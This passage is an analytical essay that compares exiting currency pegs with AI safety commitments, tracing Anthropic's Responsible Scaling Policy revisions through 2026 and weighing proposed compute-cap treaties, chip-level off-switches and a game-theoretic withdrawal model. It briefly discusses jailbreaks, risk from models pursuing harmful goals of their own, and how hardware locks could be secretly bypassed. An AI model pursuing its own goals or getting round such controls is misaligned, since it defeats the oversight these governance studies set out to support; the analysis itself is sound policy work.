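Haubrich and Ritter then let the government break its commitment at a cost and make a new one later, also at a cost. The government now keeps an existing rule through shocks that would have stopped it from adopting that rule. Two governments in the same circumstances may follow different policies because they started from different ones. On this view, the United States abandoned its rule when it left gold in the Civil War and committed itself again with the Resumption Act of 1875. Bordo and Kydland instead treat the whole episode as part of one rule.

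Raising the cost of breaking the rule makes the government keep it through larger shocks, but hardly changes its willingness to commit. This seems to contradict Cukierman and colleagues, who think that exit costs discourage governments from committing. The difference probably comes from how likely a breach is. Shocks large enough to break the rule are rare in Haubrich and Ritter's example, so the government gives little weight to the cost of breaking it. A country with large and frequent shocks has more reason to expect to incur that cost.

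### How long pegs last

Estimates of how long pegs last depend on whether a devaluation counts as ending the peg. Klein and Marion (1994), in *Explaining the Duration of Exchange-Rate Pegs*, studied 16 Latin American countries and Jamaica from 1957 to 1991. In the 1997 published version, the median peg lasted ten months. Other economists count a peg as continuing if the government devalues and fixes the rate again. Aşıcı, Ivanova and Wyplosz (2005), in *How to Exit From Fixed Exchange Rate Regimes?*, cite an average of about eight years for pegged regimes in emerging markets since the early 1970s. Klein and Shambaugh (2006), in *The Nature of Exchange Rate Regimes*, found that pegs often break, but many last and governments tend to restore the broken ones. A country with a peg today will therefore probably have one in future, though perhaps at another rate.

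Klein and Marion also found that a change of government, whether regular or irregular, affects the likelihood of a devaluation. They interpret this as a change in the political cost of devaluing. A new leader who never promised to keep the peg may lose less by abandoning it than a predecessor who did. For example, De la Rúa had campaigned on the one-to-one rate, and Argentina gave it up within weeks of his resignation. The cost of exit can therefore fall suddenly even if the law and contracts stay the same.

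### Do longer pegs end more painfully?

*Exits from Heavily Managed Exchange Rate Regimes* (Detragiache, Okada and Mody, 2005) found that the currency lost value after almost every move to a more flexible exchange rate. The data cover 63 exits between 1980 and 2001, 32 of which count as disorderly because the currency went into free fall within a year. *Pegged Exchange Rate Regimes* (Aizenman and Glick, 2005) used the same data to study output. Growth typically slowed before an exit, averaged almost zero in the year after it and then recovered. Output shrank in the year after the disorderly exits.

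Aizenman and Glick then compared how long each peg had lasted with the lower of the growth rates in the year of exit and the year after. They left out Iraq, where output fell by almost 40 percent. Each extra month of a peg was associated with growth 0.0061 percentage points lower across all exits and 0.0172 points lower across the disorderly ones. The table converts their estimates into the difference in growth for a peg that lasted ten years longer.

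| Exits | Number | Growth lower by (percentage points) | Variation explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1980–2001 | 62 | 0.7 | 7 |
| Disorderly, 1980–2001 | 32 | 2.1 | 27 |
| All, 1990–2001 | 32 | 1.3 | 17 |
| Disorderly, 1990–2001 | 18 | 1.9 | 28 |

All four estimates are statistically significant, but the length of a peg explains only part of what happens when it ends. The estimates predict a fall in output of about 2.9 percent for a disorderly exit from a peg that had lasted as long as Argentina's, but Argentina's output fell by 10.9 percent in 2002. The estimates also don't account for other ways old and young pegs might differ, such as debt or the state of the banks.

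Aizenman and Glick explain the pattern by extending Obstfeld's model. In the model, a government delegates monetary policy to officials who dislike inflation more than the public does. These officials keep the exchange rate fixed after small shocks and devalue after larger ones, though by less than the public would like. Only a very large shock makes replacing the whole regime worth the cost, and a big devaluation follows.

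If the chance of surviving any one period is Γ, the peg lasts Γ/(1 − Γ) periods on average. That is nine periods if the chance is 90 percent and 19 if it is 95 percent. Raising the cost of changing the regime lowers expected inflation and makes the peg last longer. But it then takes a worse shock to end the regime, so output is lower when that happens. Aizenman and Glick call this a trap, though they say the early gain in credibility may still make such a peg worth having.

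In this model, long pegs end badly largely because only severe shocks can break them, and such shocks would reduce output under any exchange rate. The regression therefore cannot show that a country would have lost less by leaving earlier. An earlier exit would have reduced the loss only if the exit cost rose over time, as it did in Argentina, or if the government used up money it could have spent on a better exit.

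### Countries that leave and countries that stay

Governments also do not leave pegs at random. If a country with strong banks and ample reserves floats its currency in a calm year and does well, the reason may be the timing, or it may be the banks and reserves. A country that speculators force out is usually in trouble already. Comparing the two will therefore exaggerate the benefit of leaving voluntarily.

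Aşıcı and colleagues tried to correct for this. They compared 57 exits since 1975 with 541 three-year periods in which a country kept its peg. They estimated how likely each country was to leave its peg and used those estimates to adjust their comparison of outcomes after the exits. Exits were more likely when reserves had been falling and the currency was overvalued. After the adjustment, longer pegs were still associated with a worse change in output relative to its trend. The method assumes that unexplained differences between countries follow a bell curve, which the researchers acknowledge is probably untrue.

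They also doubt that economists should divide exits into orderly and disorderly ones. If these were two distinct kinds of event, the changes in output after exit should form two clusters, but they form only one. This weakens the steepest of Aizenman and Glick's estimates, since the 32 disorderly exits were classified using a cut-off that researchers chose. The currency also collapsed in all 32, and whatever caused the collapse may have hurt output too.

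Exits that begin in calm conditions are hard to find. Central Banking's *Exits from heavily managed exchange rate regimes*, a summary of the work by Detragiache and colleagues, reports that orderly and disorderly exits began in broadly similar conditions, with an overvalued currency, falling reserves, budget difficulties and high world interest rates. Few examples therefore support the advice to leave a peg while conditions are good, which the IMF's evaluators gave in hindsight about Argentina. Aşıcı and colleagues do find that exits go better in good conditions, but they call leaving at such a time an unnatural step for policymakers. Balanced budgets made little measurable difference to how exits turned out. Capital controls made exits more likely but also milder, perhaps because they slowed capital flight.

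Most of the pegs in these studies were softer than a currency board, so the estimates provide little evidence about the hardest commitments. Aizenman and Glick's regression also includes only pegs that ended in a more flexible rate. This excludes Hong Kong, which has kept its peg for 43 years, and would exclude Latvia and Bulgaria, which gave up their pegs to adopt the euro.

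## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023–2026

From September 2023 to February 2026, the AI company Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Like a currency peg, the promise was meant to hold even when it became hard to keep. But Anthropic's board could rewrite it, so the company could abandon it far more easily than a government can abandon a currency board. Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to pause.

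### The policy of September 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy was built from if-then commitments, which required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became the nonprofit METR, helped develop the idea.

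In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make it hard for criminals and terrorists to steal the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. It could release the model only if experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

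Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and also whenever their effective compute had risen fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were supposed to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the trigger at one test would therefore have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still be below the dangerous level.

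If a model triggered the tests before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once the safeguards were ready, or sooner if closer study showed that the tests had been too cautious. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, much as a currency board holds reserves.

### From "extreme emergency" to ordinary competition

The first version had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it. It would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. Anthropic added in a footnote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

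Anthropic repeated its promise in the second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) but widened the exception. Williams and Freund quote the new clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate.

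A rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe would be rare, but having a competitor close behind is normal in business. Companies also train models in private, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a competitor really was about to pass a threshold. War had been a much clearer trigger for suspending gold payments. In 2023, METR had proposed a partial remedy, under which a developer using such a clause would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. That admission would have made the clause embarrassing to use, as asking for a devaluation was in the European Monetary System.

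Other companies wrote similar exceptions. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it could lower its required safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google DeepMind was less specific, writing in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

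### What the promise achieved

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold. This rule took effect in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people build biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says it could do all this at reasonable cost.

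Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3.0, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without something like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal made it harder to put off. He is unsure whether the result justified the effort and worries that the focus on stolen weights drew attention away from more routine security. This is an insider's view, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built without the policy.

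In May 2025, the month it activated the security standard, Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. On 14 May, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the weights, from the threats the standard covered. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the weapons risk came mainly from jailbreaks, which would give many more people access to an unguarded model.

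The policy also influenced other companies and governments. According to Williams and Freund, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic's commitment to pause was not tested in 2025, because the company had the safeguards it needed.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, such as keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. The second covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including protecting the most capable models from theft by governments. Anthropic promises to argue for these stronger measures but does not commit to following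 them alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in building a "highly capable" model, one that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that it could adopt as cheaply as a competitor, though not necessarily to delay development until it does.

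Williams and Freund point out that the new policy reverses the old default. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors were careless. Under the new one, Anthropic starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If its case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company. An outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant information from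 the public version.

The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but achievable, and the company grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them.

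Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The table is based on the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on the earlier versions.

| Version | Date | Main changes to the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promises to pause if safeguards are not ready, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Widens the exception to cover competitors, and allows six months between tests instead of three |
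| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause, and adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
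| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research, and lets fewer employees see complete Risk Reports |

In version 3.4, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even where it has made no promise. That leaves pausing to its discretion.

### Why Anthropic changed course

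Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all AI developers do. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. The weak evidence made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act.

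A single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had expected governments to take more interest as AI grew more dangerous, but US policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

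Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. He expected that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity and that the public would think Anthropic was exaggerating the danger.

Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could badly damage Anthropic, so its staff were under enormous pressure to find that it had not. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself. Argentina's authorities were similarly discouraged from measuring how much the country's banks would lose in a devaluation, because acting on bad news would have been very damaging.

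On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not yet crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. According to the company's history of the policy, Anthropic (2026), ruling out this capability was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway. Version 3.0 then removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

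These arguments differ in strength. The difficulty of the safeguards explains why Anthropic might have had to pause, but not why it could not keep its promise, which was to pause in that case. Anthropic chose to drop the commitment, and the case for doing so rests on the prediction that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the world less safe. That may be right, but a pause might instead have convinced governments that the danger was real. Karnofsky accepts that this could happen in some circumstances, but he objects to promising a pause before anyone knows what the circumstances will be.

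### Did people have reason to think it was binding?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had presented it as a firm commitment he should hold the company to. He argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can simply change the commitment when the time comes.

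Karnofsky replied that his earlier writing had presented such policies mainly as a route to regulation and had discussed escape clauses. Habryka largely accepted this, but said it was not what the employees had told him. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have taken the policy as a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

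Karnofsky did not accept that the company could revise the policy whenever it liked, since he had started pushing for the change in February 2025 and it had taken a year of hard work. That shows there was some resistance inside Anthropic, but nobody outside the company's governing bodies could block the change. Another critic said people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had changed their plans as a result.

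Williams and Freund were also critical at first, because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning and attracted much more attention than a report in which Anthropic admits to a high risk and defends going ahead. They feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding similar reports. They also noted that Anthropic sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

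On reflection, they viewed the change more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and thought that keeping the promise but later using the escape clause would give the company a reason to play down the danger from its own models. They preferred an honest change of policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They thought the new reports were useful, but wanted more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals. They concluded that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies responded.

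The criticism continued into November 2026, when a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, shortly before its shares began trading. "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February decision to drop the commitment to pause. The signers disagreed widely about AI and included both safety researchers and people who wanted AI development to go faster.

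### How the promise compares with a peg

Anthropic could drop its commitment without changing any law. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could propose a change, and the board could approve it after consulting the trust. No customer's contract or savings depended on the commitment to pause, so ending it caused nothing like Argentina's run on the banks. Because the commitment was easy to drop, ending it did less damage, but people also had less reason to believe Anthropic would keep it.

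The main penalty was to Anthropic's reputation. That could matter a good deal, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because of its responsible practices. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in the months before November 2026, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Investors were less troubled, and the share sale raised a record $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

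Reputation protects a promise like this less well than it protects a peg, because it is much harder to observe when AI begins to automate its own development than to observe an exchange rate. In version 3.4, Anthropic's test for this is whether progress is twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, with automation a plausible cause. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

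In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI itself. Outsiders cannot tell from this estimate whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The rate sounds close to it, but METR looked at a narrower range of abilities and compared progress with the previous year, when AI was already helping.

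The competitor clause of version 2 also made it easy to pass off an ordinary temptation as an emergency. US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei in ABC News, so Anthropic could nearly always have pointed to a competitor close to the next threshold. Whether that competitor had equivalent safeguards would have been a matter of judgement.

### An orderly exit or a breach?

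Anthropic left its commitment in several of the ways economists advise governments to leave a currency peg. It acted before a crisis, explained its reasons, kept its existing safeguards and replaced the old promise. Karnofsky argued that waiting until a pause was due would have shown other companies that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. By that standard, Anthropic's exit in February 2026 resembles the one Argentina could have made from its peg in 1996 or 1997.

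But Anthropic did not use its escape clause. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers moved ahead, had "not yet arisen". It changed the rule because it expected that situation, and set no date for restoring the general commitment. The decision was therefore closer to a devaluation than to a suspension of gold payments.

Anthropic broke no formal rule, because it had always reserved the right to revise the policy and it followed its own procedure for doing so. But many people had understood the policy as a promise that the revision broke, and Anthropic's own employees had encouraged that understanding.

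### A delay without a promise

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had nonetheless postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment (making a model act on human intentions and values). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had also recently held back the general release of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough.

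These delays support the view that a company can show restraint without a binding rule, as central banks did when they ended the inflation of the 1970s. They are weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if restraint meant giving up a great deal. Anthropic chose how long to delay training, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

Amodei still calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. According to Nolan, Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

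He also wants legislation that could stop companies from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve too. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, but a law would also bind its American competitors. Restraining developers in other countries would take an agreement between governments.

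## Proposed AI agreements that enforce themselves

No international agreement limits how powerful an AI system anyone may build, but researchers have drafted several. One detailed draft treaty would cap the computing power used to train AI models. Another proposal would build limits into the chips, which would stop working unless governments kept renewing their permission. No government has adopted either proposal, and the chip scheme is still mostly theoretical.

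### A treaty that caps training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They think a halt might have to last for decades.

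The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training some of the models available in 2025 had already taken more than that, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to a declared facility within 120 days.

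A fixed cap on computing weakens over time. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, a run at the cap would achieve what now takes 81 times as much computing. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance general AI.

Exceeding the cap without authorisation would trigger enforcement, because the draft presumes that anyone who does so is trying to build superintelligence. Very little of that enforcement would be automatic. A state that suspected another would notify it, and the accused would have five days to explain. The treaty's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, demand that a violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a state with credible evidence could sabotage or bomb another's data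 centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review whether the attack was justified.

The council decides by consensus, so China or the United States could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. A government blocked by such a veto would have to rely on its own intelligence services. If they confirmed its fears, it could impose sanctions and then use force.

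The head of the treaty's technical body could change the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Lasting changes would need both American and Chinese consent.

A state could leave the treaty on 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Leaving would not free it to work towards superintelligence, because the remaining parties could still attack its facilities if it did.

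### Chips that need permission to run

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip with thousands of small security circuits, each controlling a function the chip needs, such as addition or data routing. When the chip powers on, each circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to the chip's authoriser, who signs a licence valid only for that number. The circuit checks the signature, adds to its allowance and then subtracts one for every operation. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops and the chip no longer works properly.

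*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the chip stops by default because its owner could block any signal to switch it off. Petrie calculates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. To use a stolen chip, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts they control.

Petrie leaves open who would issue the licences. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests a related scheme in which a few major states hold the keys. The chips would enforce shared rules, for instance by blocking the training of models above a certain size unless they passed safety checks. All the key-holding states would have to sign any change. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chips would then lock unless the states had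 agreed on new rules or a majority had extended the old ones.

Under MIRI's treaty, a suspected cheat can keep training until another state acts, whereas under the chip scheme, everyone's chips stop unless governments sign extensions to keep them running. This gives the signers a great deal of power. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules while secretly keeping some of its own chips on the old ones. If an extension took two signatures out of three, two states could withhold theirs to extract concessions from the third.

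A state could not leave this scheme just by announcing its exit, because its chips would keep enforcing the rules. It would have to make unrestricted chips, which would take long enough for others to react, or secretly find a way around the locks.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that chips restricted to approved work were two to five years away. Older, unrestricted chips would stay in use for years after that. MIRI's draft does not depend on restricted chips, but it mentions shared off-switches and joint licences as ways to make withdrawal harder.

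### Escape clauses in trade agreements

Almost all trade agreements let a country temporarily suspend some of its promises, for instance when a surge of imports threatens an industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why with a model of two governments that promise each other low trade barriers. Neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection in future. A government that gives in can either abandon the agreement for good or accept a penalty, raise its barriers for a while and then return to the agreement.

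Suppose that continued cooperation is worth 6 to a government. If the penalty for suspending its promise is 1, the government suspends it whenever the political gain is greater than 1, and the agreement achieves little. If the penalty is 5, the government keeps its promise unless the gain is greater than 5, in which case it suspends the promise, accepts the penalty and returns to the agreement. If the penalty is 8, the government never accepts it, because it loses only 6 by quitting. It then quits for good the first time the gain rises above 6.

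The best penalty is therefore severe enough to discourage casual use but no worse than the consequences of quitting. Such a clause can make an agreement last longer, and it makes the agreement easier to sign because governments know they will have some relief from pressures they cannot foresee. The institution in charge only has to tell the other members when a government has borne the penalty, and does not need to punish that government itself.

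Countries seem to prefer clauses that don't require compensation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, entitled exporters to compensation when a country used its main escape clause. Countries invoked that clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used the treaty's rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), which required no compensation, more than 2,000 times after 1970. But the two provisions deal with different complaints, so the compensation requirement may explain only part of the gap.

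Arms-control treaties often let a state withdraw but seldom let it suspend its obligations and resume them later. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over weapons than over trade. An AI cap would resemble both arms-control and trade treaties. It would restrain a technology with military uses, but it would also hold back companies that have a lot of money at stake and would lobby for relief.

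### Withdrawal with notice

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had served its purpose. The treaties mainly cover one state leaving early. Many require that state to cite extraordinary events, but the state judges whether those events justify leaving. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and rogue states.

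If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, a state can still leave under international law when all the other parties consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. An unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, under narrow conditions.

For a compute cap, Finke recommends four months' notice, roughly the time it took to build the fastest large data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement began to catch up, a member could leave in time to stay ahead. But the other members would also get only four months' warning. MIRI's proposed 12 months would give them longer to respond, though a government that feared a rival might not be willing to wait a year and give up its chips.

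Finke's proposed agreement would end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A known end date is also risky, because developers who expect no extension can spend the last months preparing to race.

### One state suspects another

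Suppose states A and B have agreed on a compute cap, and A's intelligence service finds what may be a secret data centre in B. Aarne and Petrie's model of such agreements can be used to work out what A should do. A working agreement is worth 100 to each state. If it collapses, they race. Winning the race is worth 150 and losing is worth nothing, and there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Aarne and Petrie consider the figures for winning and for catastrophe reasonable, though nobody can measure them. They acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose the race than suffer a catastrophe, which could make leaving somewhat more tempting than it is in the model.

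Suppose also that the first state to break the cap has a 70 percent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. If A knows that B is complying, breaking the cap is worth 150 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 94.5, so A does better by staying. Aarne and Petrie's model does not include suspicion, but it is easy to add. Assume that if A leaves while B is already cheating, each has an even chance of winning.

| A's choice | Value to A if B is complying | Value to A if B is cheating |
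|---|---|---|
| Stay | 100 | 40.5 |
| Leave freely | 94.5 | 67.5 |
| Leave at a cost of 10 | 84.5 | 57.5 |
| Suspend at a cost of 3, and find out the truth | 97 | 64.5 |

If A can leave freely, it should do so once it puts the chance that B is cheating above about 17 percent. More generally, let V be the value of winning relative to the agreement, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Here that is 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. Let s be the chance that the first state to break the cap wins. The level of suspicion at which A leaves is

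p* = (1 − Vs)/(1 − V/2)

B can do the same calculation. Even an honest B may worry that A is about to leave, and A may worry that this fear will make B leave first. If each thinks the other is more than 17 percent likely to leave, both leave, even though both would have preferred to keep the agreement. Expected withdrawal can start a race, just as expected devaluation can break a peg in Obstfeld's model.

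Faster detection makes this much less likely. If the first state to break the cap wins only 60 percent of the time, A stays until its suspicion reaches 58 percent. If breaking first gives no advantage, suspicion alone never makes leaving worthwhile.

If neither state could leave, neither would have to fear the other's departure, and this kind of panic could not start. But if B really was cheating, A would be left with 40.5 instead of 67.5 and would have a strong reason to break the cap secretly or attack the data centre.

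With an exit cost of 10, A leaves at 48 percent suspicion instead of 17 percent. If the cost were above 27, A would stay even if it were certain that B was cheating, so it would be no better off than with no exit.

In a temporary suspension, A might give 30 days' notice, show its evidence to an international inspectorate and accept extra inspections of its own sites as a penalty. B would have to open the suspected building. In the meantime, A could gather chips and build data centres beyond the normal limits, but it still could not train above the cap. If the inspectors cleared B, A would return to the old limits on a fixed date. If they found a violation or B kept them out, A could withdraw without a further penalty.

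If A loses 3 by suspending, suspending is better for it than staying once its suspicion passes 11 percent, and better than leaving with no loss until its suspicion reaches 45 percent. If A loses 10 by leaving, suspending is better than leaving however suspicious A is. As in the trade model, the clause works best when A loses something by suspending but more by leaving. If A lost nothing by suspending, it would suspend on the slightest suspicion.

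These figures assume that inspectors discover the truth quickly and that B does not treat A's notice as the start of a race. They also assume that the accused state cannot veto inspections, though it apparently could under MIRI's draft. Even an honest government might refuse entry to protect military secrets, and A would still not know whether B had cheated.

### How the cost of exit could grow

An AI cap could become harder to abandon as people arranged their affairs around it. If hospitals, banks and factories depended on approved models and licensed chips, refusing to renew the licences would hurt them as well as any secret project. Governments would have a stronger reason to keep the agreement, but a break would do far more damage, just as Argentina's dollar debts made the peso's fall more damaging. Officials might also avoid preparing for a shutdown, for fear of suggesting that they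 expected one.

As a partial remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest that when permission expires, a chip could fall back on basic rules that still allow small jobs and certain models already approved as safe. Ordinary users could then carry on during a dispute, but such rules would be very hard to build into the first versions of these chips.

Countries could keep adding unlocked chips under an agreement that relied only on inspections. If the agreement collapsed, they could immediately use them all for the training it had banned, and the race would be faster the more chips they had added.

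Locks would reduce this danger but increase another. If one state secretly learned to bypass the locks, its rivals' chips would still be capped while its own were not, which would increase the advantage of breaking the agreement first. In the example, once that advantage reaches about 74 percent, each state has reason to leave even if it fully trusts the other. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on locks, as long as it dealt with the risks that led states to sign it.

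### How AI differs from money

A government usually adopts a currency peg by itself and can keep it even if other countries abandon theirs. An AI cap, however, loses much of its value to a state if its rival ignores it. When one state leaves, the others have less reason to stay, which is an argument for making exit difficult. But a state whose rival has already broken the cap gains little by obeying it alone, so the agreement also needs a way to release that state.

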